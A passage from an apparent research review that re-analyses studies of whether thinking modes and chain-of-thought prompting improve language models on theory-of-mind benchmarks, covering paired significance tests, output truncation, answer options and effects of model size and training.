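| Condition | Hi-ToM accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking off, no request for steps | 52.5 |
| Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | 64.7 |
| Thinking on, both prompts averaged | 68.0 |

Compared with direct answering, thinking adds about 15 points instead of 9, and an ordinary step-by-step prompt adds about 12. The 8B model's loss would also be somewhat smaller against a purely direct baseline, since the step-by-step prompt seems to help that model too.

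### The paired test on Qwen3-32B

Gong and colleagues report how many questions Qwen3-32B solved in both modes, which makes it possible to run the paired test from the start of this report. There are 240 questions at each order. At the fourth order, the model solved 58 in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. The effect is (49 − 39)/240, or 4.2 points, and

z = (49 − 39)/√(49 + 39) = 10/9.38 ≈ 1.07.

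A difference this large would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the fourth-order gain is weak evidence of anything. The other orders give a clearer picture:

| Order | Both modes | Only with thinking | Only without | Neither | Effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 233 | 7 | 0 | 0 | +2.9 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 135 | 51 | 16 | 38 | +14.6 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 87 | 57 | 44 | 52 | +5.4 | 1.29 |
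| 3 | – | – | – | – | +20.0 | at least 3.2 |
| 4 | 58 | 49 | 39 | 94 | +4.2 | 1.07 |

At the third order, the two scores alone set a minimum for z. The model got 139 questions right with thinking and 91 without, so even if it had solved no question in both modes, z would be 48/√230, or 3.2. The gains at the first and third orders are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while those at the second and fourth could be. If each question does appear twice with different prompts, there is less independent evidence than these figures assume. At the extreme, if both copies always get the same result, every z shrinks by a factor of √2, and the fourth-order value drops to about 0.75.

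Gong and colleagues instead conclude from the same counts that the two modes have complementary strengths. Choosing the right mode for each question would give correct answers to 146 of the 240 fourth-order questions, or 61%, against 45% with thinking alone. But two unreliable methods will often disagree even if neither has a special strength. If success in one mode were independent of success in the other, the modes would share about 43 correct answers (107 × 97/240), and they actually share 58. Running the same mode twice with slightly different wording would be a useful check. If those two runs also disagreed on 80 or 90 questions, the disagreement between the modes would be little evidence of complementary strengths.

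### Do long traces cause failure?

Gong and colleagues claim that prolonged thinking makes accuracy collapse. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong answers become more common as the order rises. When they raised o3's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks, from the lowest level to the highest, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference.

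The link between length and error is weak evidence by itself, because hard questions can produce both long traces and wrong answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers tend to be longer across many kinds of task. On belief questions, the link is inconsistent. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* that every reasoning model they examined wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones on a reworded version of ToMi. On MMToM-QA, where the model infers the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home, wrong answers took about as many tokens as right ones, or fewer.

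Truncation may be a simpler explanation for the Hi-ToM results. Gong and colleagues set a maximum output length of 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages four to five characters per token, so the limit is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors peak. Truncation would produce such a peak by stopping all the longer traces at about the same length. This explanation is an inference, because the paper does not report how many outputs reached the limit.

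The experiments with shorter thinking support it. Gong and colleagues forced Qwen3 to answer by stopping its trace after a set number of tokens and adding the marker that ends thinking. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, the 8B model scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% without a cap and 55.8% with thinking off. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,000 tokens as this model's best cap.) For the 32B model, the best cap was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the output limit. Cutting the last 48 tokens of a trace can hardly prevent overthinking, but forcing the model to answer before the limit could raise its score a lot.

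With the best cap, thinking raises the 8B model's score on Hi-ToM by 14.8 points instead of lowering it by 7.7. Gong and colleagues chose that cap using the same questions they report it on, which inflates the result, but probably by much less than the 22.5-point difference.

The output limit could account for some of the results but not others:

| Result | Could truncation explain it? | Reason |
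|---|---|---|
| R1's errors on Hi-ToM peak at 8,000–10,000 characters | Yes | The limit falls there |
| Qwen3-8B loses more at higher orders | Yes | Harder questions lead to longer traces |
| o3 does worse on Hi-ToM with more effort | Yes, if the limit applied | OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output, so less room remains for the answer |
| A cap on thinking helps Qwen3-8B | Yes | The cap forces an answer |
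| Both Qwen3 models lose on ToMATO | Perhaps in part | Forcing earlier answers recovers some accuracy, but errors there don't cluster as sharply at one length |
| Qwen3-32B gains on Hi-ToM | No | Missing answers would make the gain smaller |
| Both Qwen3 models gain on ToMBench | No | Missing answers would make the gain smaller |

Counting the outputs that reached the limit without giving an answer, for each mode and order, would settle most of this. The capped 8B model got about 270 more Hi-ToM questions right than the uncapped one. If fewer than 270 of the 1,200 uncapped outputs reached the limit without an answer, truncation cannot explain the whole gap. Excluding the unfinished outputs from the score would not be enough, because they probably belong to the harder questions. A better test would be to rerun those questions with a limit of, say, 30,000 tokens.

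Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. The closest newer results are in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on 400 Hi-ToM questions with chain-of-thought prompting. Gemini-3-Flash scored 92.3% overall and Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5%. On fourth-order questions they scored 83.8% and 85.0%, about twice Qwen3-32B's score with thinking on. GPT-5.4, which scored 77.8% overall, used an average of only about 600 tokens per question, and Gemini-3-Flash used only about 1,100. Written reasoning can clearly work on high-order questions. But the paper has no direct-answer condition, and its results can't show whether the older models failed because they reasoned badly or because they ran out of tokens.

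Truncation is also unlikely to be the only problem. Gong and colleagues read traces that led to wrong answers and found ordinary mistakes about beliefs. Sometimes the model updated a character's belief after a move made when the character had already left. Other times it treated one character's claim as a fact that everyone now knew. Gong and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurred, so it is unclear how much of the loss these mistakes could explain.

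### Stopping early and hiding the options

Gong and colleagues built two methods to test their explanation. The first, Slow-to-Fast, treats the word "wait" as a sign that a model is reasoning without making progress. At the third "wait" it ends the trace and asks for an answer. On Hi-ToM this raised the score of the 8B model from 48.1% to 55.7%, and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-32B's score barely changed (68.0% to 68.2%). On ToMBench none of the five models gained more than 0.2 points, and one lost 2.9.

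These gains have the same weakness as those from the caps, because ending traces early also prevents truncation. For the 8B model, Slow-to-Fast only brought the score back to its level with thinking off, while the cap of 1,500 tokens scored 15 points higher. Either the third "wait" often comes while the model is still making progress, or some traces contain few "waits" and run into the limit anyway. In either case, the result doesn't support the idea that this model should think as little as possible.

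The second method concerns answer options. Gong and colleagues noticed traces that searched for reasons to pick one of Hi-ToM's 15 options instead of following the story. They call this option matching. When they removed the options and asked for the place directly, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | With options | Without options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 | +14.2 |
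| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 62.9 | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7 | 51.0 | −4.7 |

Without options, thinking raises the 8B model's score by 11.9 points. Changing the cap on thinking also turned the model's loss into a gain. The comparison between the 8B and 32B models in the main results is therefore poor evidence that thinking harms small models and helps large ones. It may partly reflect how often each model finished its answer.

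Option matching is a plausible reason for the change, and the printed traces look more orderly without the options. But a model that goes through 15 options writes more, so removing them may simply have let more traces finish. The drop with thinking off must have another cause, because those answers are much shorter. A list of places probably helps a model that hasn't worked out the answer, if only by ruling out places not on it.

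Think-to-Match, the second method, hides the options while the model thinks, then shows them and asks for a choice. It includes the "wait" rule, so its gains on Hi-ToM do not show which of the two explanations is right either. It did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench because many questions about motives, unlike Hi-ToM questions, have several reasonable answers, and the model needs the options to know which ones to compare. In one ToMBench story, for example, the question is why a girl, Xiao Hong, smiles at her friend. Without the options, the model guessed that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park, which was not among the four choices.

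### More effort and true beliefs

Kim and colleagues ran o1 and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, which helps test whether more thinking does harm. Their study is mainly about a method for tracking hypotheses about a character's thoughts, but it also compares direct answers, step-by-step prompts and reasoning models. They report results on true-belief and false-belief questions separately for the reworded ToMi.

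The last column below gives the measure from the previous section, which is how much more often a model names the object's original place when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. With two containers, this equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

| Model and condition | False belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 38.5 | 80.5 | 19.0 |
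| GPT-4o, step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 44.5 | 70.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 66.5 | 62.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 43.5 | 66.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | 70.5 | 46.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, direct | 39.0 | 75.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, step by step | 63.0 | 72.5 | 35.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 28.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
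| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 28.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 | 41.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 46.0 |

o3-mini's score on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5% as it thought longer, but its score in the last column did not improve. Longer thinking made the model name the original place more often, whether or not the character had seen the move.

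The step-by-step prompt made the four ordinary models 7 to 21 points better at distinguishing characters who saw the move from characters who missed it. It also pushed their answers towards false beliefs, so all four lost some accuracy on true ones. More effort made o1 better at telling the two kinds of character apart and slightly reduced its bias towards false beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 was more balanced (77.0% on false beliefs and 59.5% on true ones). QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, leaned heavily towards true beliefs (27.5% and 90.0%), so reasoning training doesn't always favour false beliefs.

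Kim and colleagues did not find the drop with higher reasoning effort that o3 showed on Hi-ToM. From low to high effort, o3-mini's score on MMToM-QA rose from 55.0% to 71.5%. The share of FANToM cases in which o1 answered every question correctly rose from 28.3% to 37.9%, although in the paper's text they describe low effort as o1's best setting on FANToM. These results make it hard to defend a general rule that more thinking harms social reasoning, but they don't refute the o3 result, because the models and test sets are different.

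In the same comparison, GPT-4o answered every FANToM question correctly in 40.7% of cases with a plain step-by-step prompt, up from 11.1% when answering directly. The reasoning models R1 and o1 at high effort scored slightly lower, both at 37.9%, so a short trace did about as well as a long one on these conversations.

### Claude on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion about thinking. They wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, so that models could not have seen them in training. Claude was the only model in the study whose thinking they could turn off entirely. It scored 0.71 with thinking and 0.50 without.

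Those numbers are scores for both the answer and the explanation, not accuracies. An item earned full marks only if both were right, and half marks if the reasoning was nearly right or the model changed its answer when asked why. De Haan and colleagues graded the trace as the explanation when thinking was on, and the reply to a follow-up question when it was off.

For example, in one item Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had put them there, and received half a mark. Counting only first answers would have widened the gap between thinking on and thinking off on this item. On another item, half a mark may mean a right first answer with a poor explanation, so we can't tell from the scores how many first answers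 were right.

The two modes differ on six of the 14 items, each by half a mark, and all six favour thinking. If each difference were equally likely to favour either mode, all six would favour the same mode about 3% of the time. But the items come in pairs that share an alteration, and the six belong to only four pairs. Counting pairs instead of items raises the probability to 12.5%. The result agrees in direction with the Qwen3-32B gains but adds little evidence for them.

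With thinking on or off, Claude scored zero on the four items in which the object is in a transparent container or on top of something. In one trace, it noted that a character had been away when a flower moved, called the story a "classic false belief task", and concluded that he would look where he had left it, even though the flower was in plain view. de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the scene. The trace also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognises a familiar type of story and applies the usual rule to an exception.

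On other tests, Claude scored so high without thinking that there was little left to improve. It got full marks on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories in both modes. On a test with questions about several layers of belief and intention, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. de Haan and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as robustness, meaning that thinking helps a model find a solution it could already reach, especially when the wording is distracting. They did not test this directly. A direct test would sample many answers with thinking off and check how often a correct one appears.

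### Acting on what others know

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can act on what others believe, using a team game that 28 models played, many of them with and without thinking. Players see objects go into containers and other players enter or leave the room. The game then names a player who will have to say what is in a container. The model can tell someone the contents, ask someone, or pass. A correct answer earns the team one point, and telling or asking loses half a point, so telling a teammate something they already know wastes half a point.

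In one case given to Claude Opus 4.6, an opponent puts an orange in the bag, and then the model's teammate leaves, followed by the opponent. The teammate will have to name what is in the bag. Without thinking, the model told the teammate about the orange, but with thinking it worked out that the teammate had seen the orange go in, so it passed. Ackerman found that the largest benefit of thinking across the models was that they stopped giving information to opponents or to people who didn't need it. Many of these are true-belief cases, so reasoning helped here on the type of question where it had hurt o3-mini.

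Thinking made the largest qualitative difference when the model itself lacked knowledge. If the model leaves the room while others stay, the contents may change while it is away, so it should ask its teammate. Without thinking, no model did notably better than chance at telling these cases from ones where it did know the contents, but with thinking, several recent models matched the human players.

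Control experiments help explain why. Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed, and had the models choose an action with thinking off. The figures are average accuracies, and always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would give 50%.

| Task | Seven capable models, story → list | Seven weakest models, story → list |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model itself know? | 53.2 → 91.9 | 39.3 → 48.9 |
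| Does the teammate know? | 89.3 → 98.1 | 44.0 → 51.7 |
| Is the teammate's belief true or false? | 64.3 → 97.4 | 42.9 → 50.2 |
| Teammate or opponent? | 60.9 → 76.6 | 48.4 → 49.1 |

The list contains the kind of record that models often write in their traces before they act. For the capable models, including it in the prompt produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that writing helps by keeping intermediate results available. When Ackerman asked capable models directly what the teammate believed in false-belief stories, they were right 99.7% of the time with thinking off. They could report the belief but often failed to use it when choosing an action.

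Reasoning also did some harm in the game. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect on models without thinking, but they confused some models that wrote traces. R1 wrote in one trace that it had left the room and the others had stayed, then concluded that the brick must still be in the basket because the story described no further moves. Under the rules, however, an absent player doesn't hear about such moves.

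Two features of the study limit what it can show about thinking modes. Ackerman groups reasoning traces with step-by-step answers from ordinary models, so not all the "thinking" results compare the same setting turned on and off. The paper also says that all models older than GPT-5 perform at chance without thinking, but in its control table GPT-4o scores 90% on whether the teammate knows.

Even with a correct record of who knew what, the weakest models were still close to chance, although they could answer simple questions about what was in the containers. Six of the seven showed no consistent improvement, while Kimi K2 rose from 40.0% to 81.7% on true and false beliefs. These results suggest that writing out who knows what is not enough if the model can't use that record to make the right choice.

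## Comparisons across model sizes

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, who popularized chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, found that it helped only models of roughly 100B parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made little logical sense and often scored lower than when they answered directly.

The 100B-parameter threshold applied to the models of 2022. Models less than a tenth of that size now gain a great deal from chain-of-thought prompting. In Kurtulush's tests on school word problems, Qwen-2.5-7B gained even more than the 32B model of the same family. Small models most likely benefit now because developers train them on far more text than anyone used in 2022, and that text probably includes many more worked solutions.

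In the prompt comparisons of 2023 and 2024, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on social questions did not consistently follow model size. On ToMBench, for example, it improved the score of the 6B ChatGLM3 but lowered that of the much larger Mixtral 8x7B. Such pairs are weak evidence about size, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Comparing several sizes from one family removes many of those differences, but few studies of social reasoning have done this both with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

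### Qwen3.5 at three sizes

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested Qwen3.5 at 4B, 35B and 397B with thinking on and off. Their questions come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model reads a post and one reply, then chooses which of four descriptions fits what the poster will believe, feel or intend in the next message. In one thread, the model has to predict that the poster will concede a point about medical progress but keep a wider worry about well-being. In a separate task, the model chooses which of two replies changed the poster's mind.

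The table gives percent accuracy with thinking off and on, and the net change in correct answers in brackets. There are 400 questions for each mental state and 200 pairs of replies.

| Question about | 4B | 35B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 66.0 → 63.5 (−10) | 71.75 → 69.75 (−8) | 80.5 → 79.0 (−6) |
| Emotion | 25.25 → 25.0 (−1) | 35.75 → 41.25 (+22) | 41.0 → 48.75 (+31) |
| Intent | 60.75 → 60.5 (−1) | 73.75 → 66.5 (−29) | 75.0 → 74.5 (−2) |
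| The more persuasive reply | 64.0 → 66.5 (+5) | 75.0 → 73.0 (−4) | 76.0 → 73.0 (−6) |

The accuracy losses on belief questions could easily be due to chance. If the two modes are treated as independent samples, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points, and the three z-scores are −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5. A paired test could be more sensitive, but it would reach a z of −2 only if the two modes disagreed on at most 25 of the 400 questions for the 4B model and at most nine for the 397B model. Qwen3-32B's modes disagreed far more often than that on Hi-ToM's belief questions. The fact that all three sizes lost accuracy adds little evidence, because if gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

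Zamani and colleagues suggest that thinking hurts performance on belief because people state their beliefs openly, so extra reasoning only adds complexity. But they run no significance test, so the difference they explain may be due to chance.

The evidence for gains on emotion is stronger, with z-scores of 1.6 at 35B and 2.2 at 397B. The 4B model scored at chance in both modes, so it had no underlying ability for thinking to improve. The 35B model's loss on intent has a z-score of −2.2, but the other two sizes lost only one and two questions, and there is no obvious reason thinking would harm only the middle size. One such result by chance is not very surprising among twelve comparisons.

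Model size mattered much more than thinking. With thinking off, accuracy on belief was 14.5 points higher for the 397B model than for the 4B model (z = 4.7).

PERSO provides little evidence about stories like Sally and Anne's. Predicting how someone will take an argument doesn't require tracking who saw what, so a small model has few steps to get wrong. The closest comparison on nested beliefs is still in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, where thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM and raised Qwen3-32B's, perhaps because the smaller model ran out of tokens more often.

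### A guessing game for four sizes

Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 in a game where players must predict one another. Their paper appears in the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind and AI, *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

Four players each name a number from 0 to 200, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins the round. If the other three all name 60, the best choice is about 26. Everyone can reason this way, so the only stable outcome is for all to name zero. People usually start well above zero and come down over several rounds.

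In the first experiment, four copies of the same model played five rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of ten such games. The 1.5B and 3B models' guesses stayed in a narrow range with or without chain-of-thought prompting. The 7B and 14B models started with better guesses and lowered them from round to round, faster with chain-of-thought prompting than without it.

This pattern is consistent with small models writing unreliable steps, but the two prompts differ in more than whether they ask for reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to work out the previous target, how the others will adjust, and the best number in response. The standard prompt also tells the model to "Reflect on the game rules and history" before giving its guess, so some baseline answers may already contain reasoning.

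In the second experiment, the four sizes played against one another, and each had to predict the average before choosing a number. Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models predicted it more accurately. Their own figures don't support this. The table shows how far each model's prediction was above or below the true average:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Mean size of error |
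|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 106 | 70 | 38.75 | 26.5 | 19.25 | |
| 1.5B | +44 | +30 | +61.25 | +12.25 | +7.25 | 31.0 |
| 3B | −6 | −30 | +11.25 | +8.5 | +15.75 | 14.3 |
| 7B | −6 | +30 | +31.25 | +23.5 | +20.75 | 22.3 |
| 14B | −6 | +30 | +31.25 | +23.5 | +5.75 | 19.3 |

The 3B model's predictions were the closest overall. The 1.5B model's last two predictions repeat the average of the previous round, which worked fairly well by then because the numbers were falling more slowly. The figures seem to come from a single game, so we can't use them to rank the four sizes. The models' choices in the first experiment are better evidence for an effect of size.

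### Motives in 29 models

The broadest comparison across model sizes is *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025), which tests reasoning about motives with 600 multiple-choice questions on 200 scenarios built from invented personas, Amazon reviews and blog posts. Some questions are about why a person did something, others are about what a person with a given motive will do, and the hardest require identifying both the motive and the action. Each of the 29 models answered every question with the options in six orders, once with a plain prompt and once with chain-of-thought prompting.

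Only three models improved with chain-of-thought prompting. Models of up to 34B parameters lost 6.88 points on average and those of 70B or more lost 3.14, so larger size seems to reduce the loss somewhat.

Much of that protection comes from how the models are grouped. The larger models' average is 3.14 only if the group includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. GPT-3.5-Turbo was one of the three models that gained. The five open models of 70B or 72B lost 4.1 points on average. The group of smaller models also includes Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has no single obvious size because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

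The chain-of-thought effects within each family, in percentage points, show no steady trend:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 7B: −17.8 | – | 72B: −1.5 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8B: −16.1 | 7B: −6.1 | 14B: −10.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: −8.4 | 9B: −13.2 | 34B: −5.5 |
| Baichuan2 | 7B: −7.5 | – | 13B: +15.2 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: −5.1 | 13B: −10.5 | 70B: −5.9 |
| Qwen | 7B: −4.5 | 14B: −12.3 | 72B: −4.4 |
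| Qwen2.5 | 7B: −3.0 | 14B: −4.7; 32B: −5.4 | 72B: −5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: +1.8 | – | 70B: −2.8 |

Five of these families have both a 7B or 8B model and a 70B or 72B model. The small models lost 5.7 points on average and the large ones lost 4.1. Without Qwen2, the small models lost 2.7 points and the large ones lost 4.7. So the apparent advantage of large models within families depends on one model, Qwen2-7B.

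With 600 questions, each effect has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points, so chance could account for most of the differences between neighbouring sizes. In Qwen2.5 the loss grows at every step up in size, but the difference between the 7B and 72B models has a z of only 0.8.

Yong and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and concluded that the steps build a tidy logical chain from motive to action, while people choose the answer that best suits the situation. They also found that models weighed too many options. If that is the cause, there is no strong reason to expect larger models to avoid it, which fits the scattered results. This explanation applies less to false-belief stories, where the rule for the correct answer is fairly strict.

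### Same size, different training

The effect can differ between models of the same size. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text. In Nickel and colleagues' altered stories, writing down beliefs lowered Llama 2's accuracy on five kinds of alteration but did not lower Llama 3's on any.

There are few questions of each kind, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Across all the altered stories, the two models' effects differ by 12 answers out of about 120 (z of about 1.1). On MotiveBench, Llama 2 70B lost 5.9 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 2.8. This also suggests that training matters, but the z is only 0.8.

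Two other pairs of models in the MotiveBench results make a better test, because the models in each pair were about equally accurate when they answered directly.

| Model | Direct | With written reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.0 | 50.2 | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1 | 65.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.4 | 53.4 | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 60.0 | +1.8 |

The two Qwen models have the same developer, size and direct-answering score, but the effect of chain-of-thought prompting differs between them by almost 15 points (z = 3.8). Neither size nor room for improvement can explain this difference. The Llama pair is weaker evidence (z = 1.9), but only the larger model, which has almost nine times as many parameters, lost accuracy.

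### What size does for direct answers

The chain-of-thought effect is measured against direct answering, so how it varies with model size also depends on how quickly direct answers improve. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured this improvement in 41 open models from five families. They used the same items as Kouwenhoven and colleagues, including the story of Ed's keys, and likewise took the place to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer.

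Only 14 of the 41 models gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, so even it had room to improve with chain-of-thought prompting.

Model size did not reliably predict performance. OLMo 2 13B did best, ahead of OLMo 2 32B. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the opposite order at the end of pre-training, which suggests that the ranking of these two models depends on the training stage.

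Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of the amount of training text in their statistical model. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) explain why that result could mislead in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They followed OLMo 2 models through training and compared them with Pythia, an older family of similar sizes trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not benefit from the extra text either, but the 7B and 13B models improved late in training. Size and text each did little without the other, and an analysis that estimates a separate effect for each can miss this.

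The 13B model's progress came with a weakness that results on true-belief questions had already suggested. Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is. The model's answers about this character still shifted towards the old location when the other character had missed the move. The model had learned to predict false beliefs without distinguishing which character held them.

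### Belief and reality inside a 7B model

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the size at which a model can keep a character's belief separate from the facts without writing out its reasoning first. Their stories are very short. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint it but not Ben. The model must complete "Carol thinks the cup is".

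Three models of about 3B parameters, each from a different family, failed, and three 7B models passed. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. Adding four solved examples to the prompt removed this order effect without a larger model, though accuracy stayed at 87%.

A second task was harder for the 3B model. The story states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, and the model has to answer a question about either her belief or the actual color. The 3B model learned from the examples to rely on the order of the sentences, and its answers about belief got worse.

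To find out how the 7B and 14B models do this, Steele and colleagues copied small parts of a model's internal state from one story to another. One part holds the colour. Replacing it changes the model's answers to questions about both belief and reality, so it doesn't record whether the colour is the believed one or the real one. A separate part, active at the end of the question, selects whether the model reports the belief or the fact. When they removed the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%.

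Some 7B models therefore already distinguish what a character believes from what is true before they generate any text. Chain-of-thought prompting can add little on a first-order question this simple.

The results were very different for second-order questions, which ask what one person thinks another person believes. For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes it is. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, failed at every size up to 32B and usually gave the true colour. Qwen2.5-7B got 9% right as a base model and 94% after instruction training, with the same number of parameters.

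Prompting could close the same gap. With solved examples, the 7B base model scored 11% and the 14B base model 37%. A prompt that worked through the nested beliefs in order, first Ben's belief and then Anna's belief about it, raised both to 100%. That is about as large as a chain-of-thought effect can be, and both models are far below Wei and colleagues' size threshold. However, the stories are only a sentence or two long and the models come from one family, so the result doesn't show how a 7B model would handle a fourth-order question in Hi-ToM.

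### When the answer is readable before the reasoning ends

Larger models may also gain less from a long trace because they reach their final answer near its beginning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and to four smaller models (1.5B to 32B) trained on R1's outputs.

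On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe could predict R1's answer early in the trace. For the 1.5B model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Results for the 7B, 14B and 32B models were similar, so most of the trend comes from the difference between the 1.5B model and R1. R1 was also trained differently from the others, so this is an imperfect test of size.

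Difficulty also mattered. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became readable to the probe only gradually as the trace went on. When Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Even a very large model can therefore need its trace to answer some questions but produce a mostly unnecessary one for others.

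The probing experiments included no belief questions. By analogy with their results, a large model might encode the answer to a Sally-Anne question before its trace begins but still need the trace for a fourth-order question. Running the same probe on each order of question in Hi-ToM would test this. An early answer isn't always correct, however. If a model immediately classifies an altered story as a standard false-belief story, the probe would find an early answer that the altered detail should have changed.

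### Five explanations

Researchers have several possible reasons for why written reasoning helps some sizes and harms others. They lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should happen as models get larger or newer |
|---|---|
| Small models write unreliable steps | Losses shrink or become gains, mostly on long stories |
| Large models are already near the ceiling | Gains shrink towards zero |
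| Small models break the output format | Losses disappear once someone recovers the unreadable answers |
| Models differ in training | Models of the same size differ widely |
| Newer models reason even under a "direct" prompt | Gains shrink towards zero, and return if the prompt prevents reasoning |

Unreliable reasoning steps could explain the results from the guessing game and Qwen3's results on Hi-ToM. Neither set of results isolates this explanation, because the game's prompts differ in several ways and the Hi-ToM scores may reflect a token limit. The scattered results from MotiveBench and PERSO don't count heavily against it, since questions about motives and opinions rarely require a long series of updates. The explanation remains plausible for long belief stories, but the evidence is thin.

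The ceiling explains why simple stories no longer show much of an effect, but even small models can reach it. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 1.7B to 3.8B on only the hardest type of BigToM question, because small models were already close to perfect on the others. A ceiling also can't explain why chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o's score on MotiveBench from 80.9% to 76.3%. Human annotators matched that benchmark's answer key 93% of the time, so GPT-4o had room to improve.

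Format failures distort some of the scores. Baichuan2-13B scored 24.6% on MotiveBench when it answered directly, well below the 7B version's 37.5%, but 39.8% with written reasoning. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of its direct answers, since the larger model is unlikely to have understood motives so much less well only when it answered directly. The same kind of problem probably caused LLaMA 65B's large loss on BigToM. Unreadable answers may also explain Qwen2-7B's drop of 17.8 points, and counting them would settle the question. These failures depend on how well a model has learned to follow instructions, and even a 65B model can have them. They can't affect the studies by Trott, Rivière, Steele and their colleagues, which take the answer from the model's probabilities.

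Differences in training are the best-supported explanation. The two 7B Qwen models had the same direct score but very different effects from chain-of-thought prompting, and instruction training raised a 7B model's score on second-order beliefs from 9% to 94%. But training is a broad explanation, because it could work by making each step more reliable or by teaching the model to answer in the right format. It is therefore more an alternative to size than to the other four explanations.

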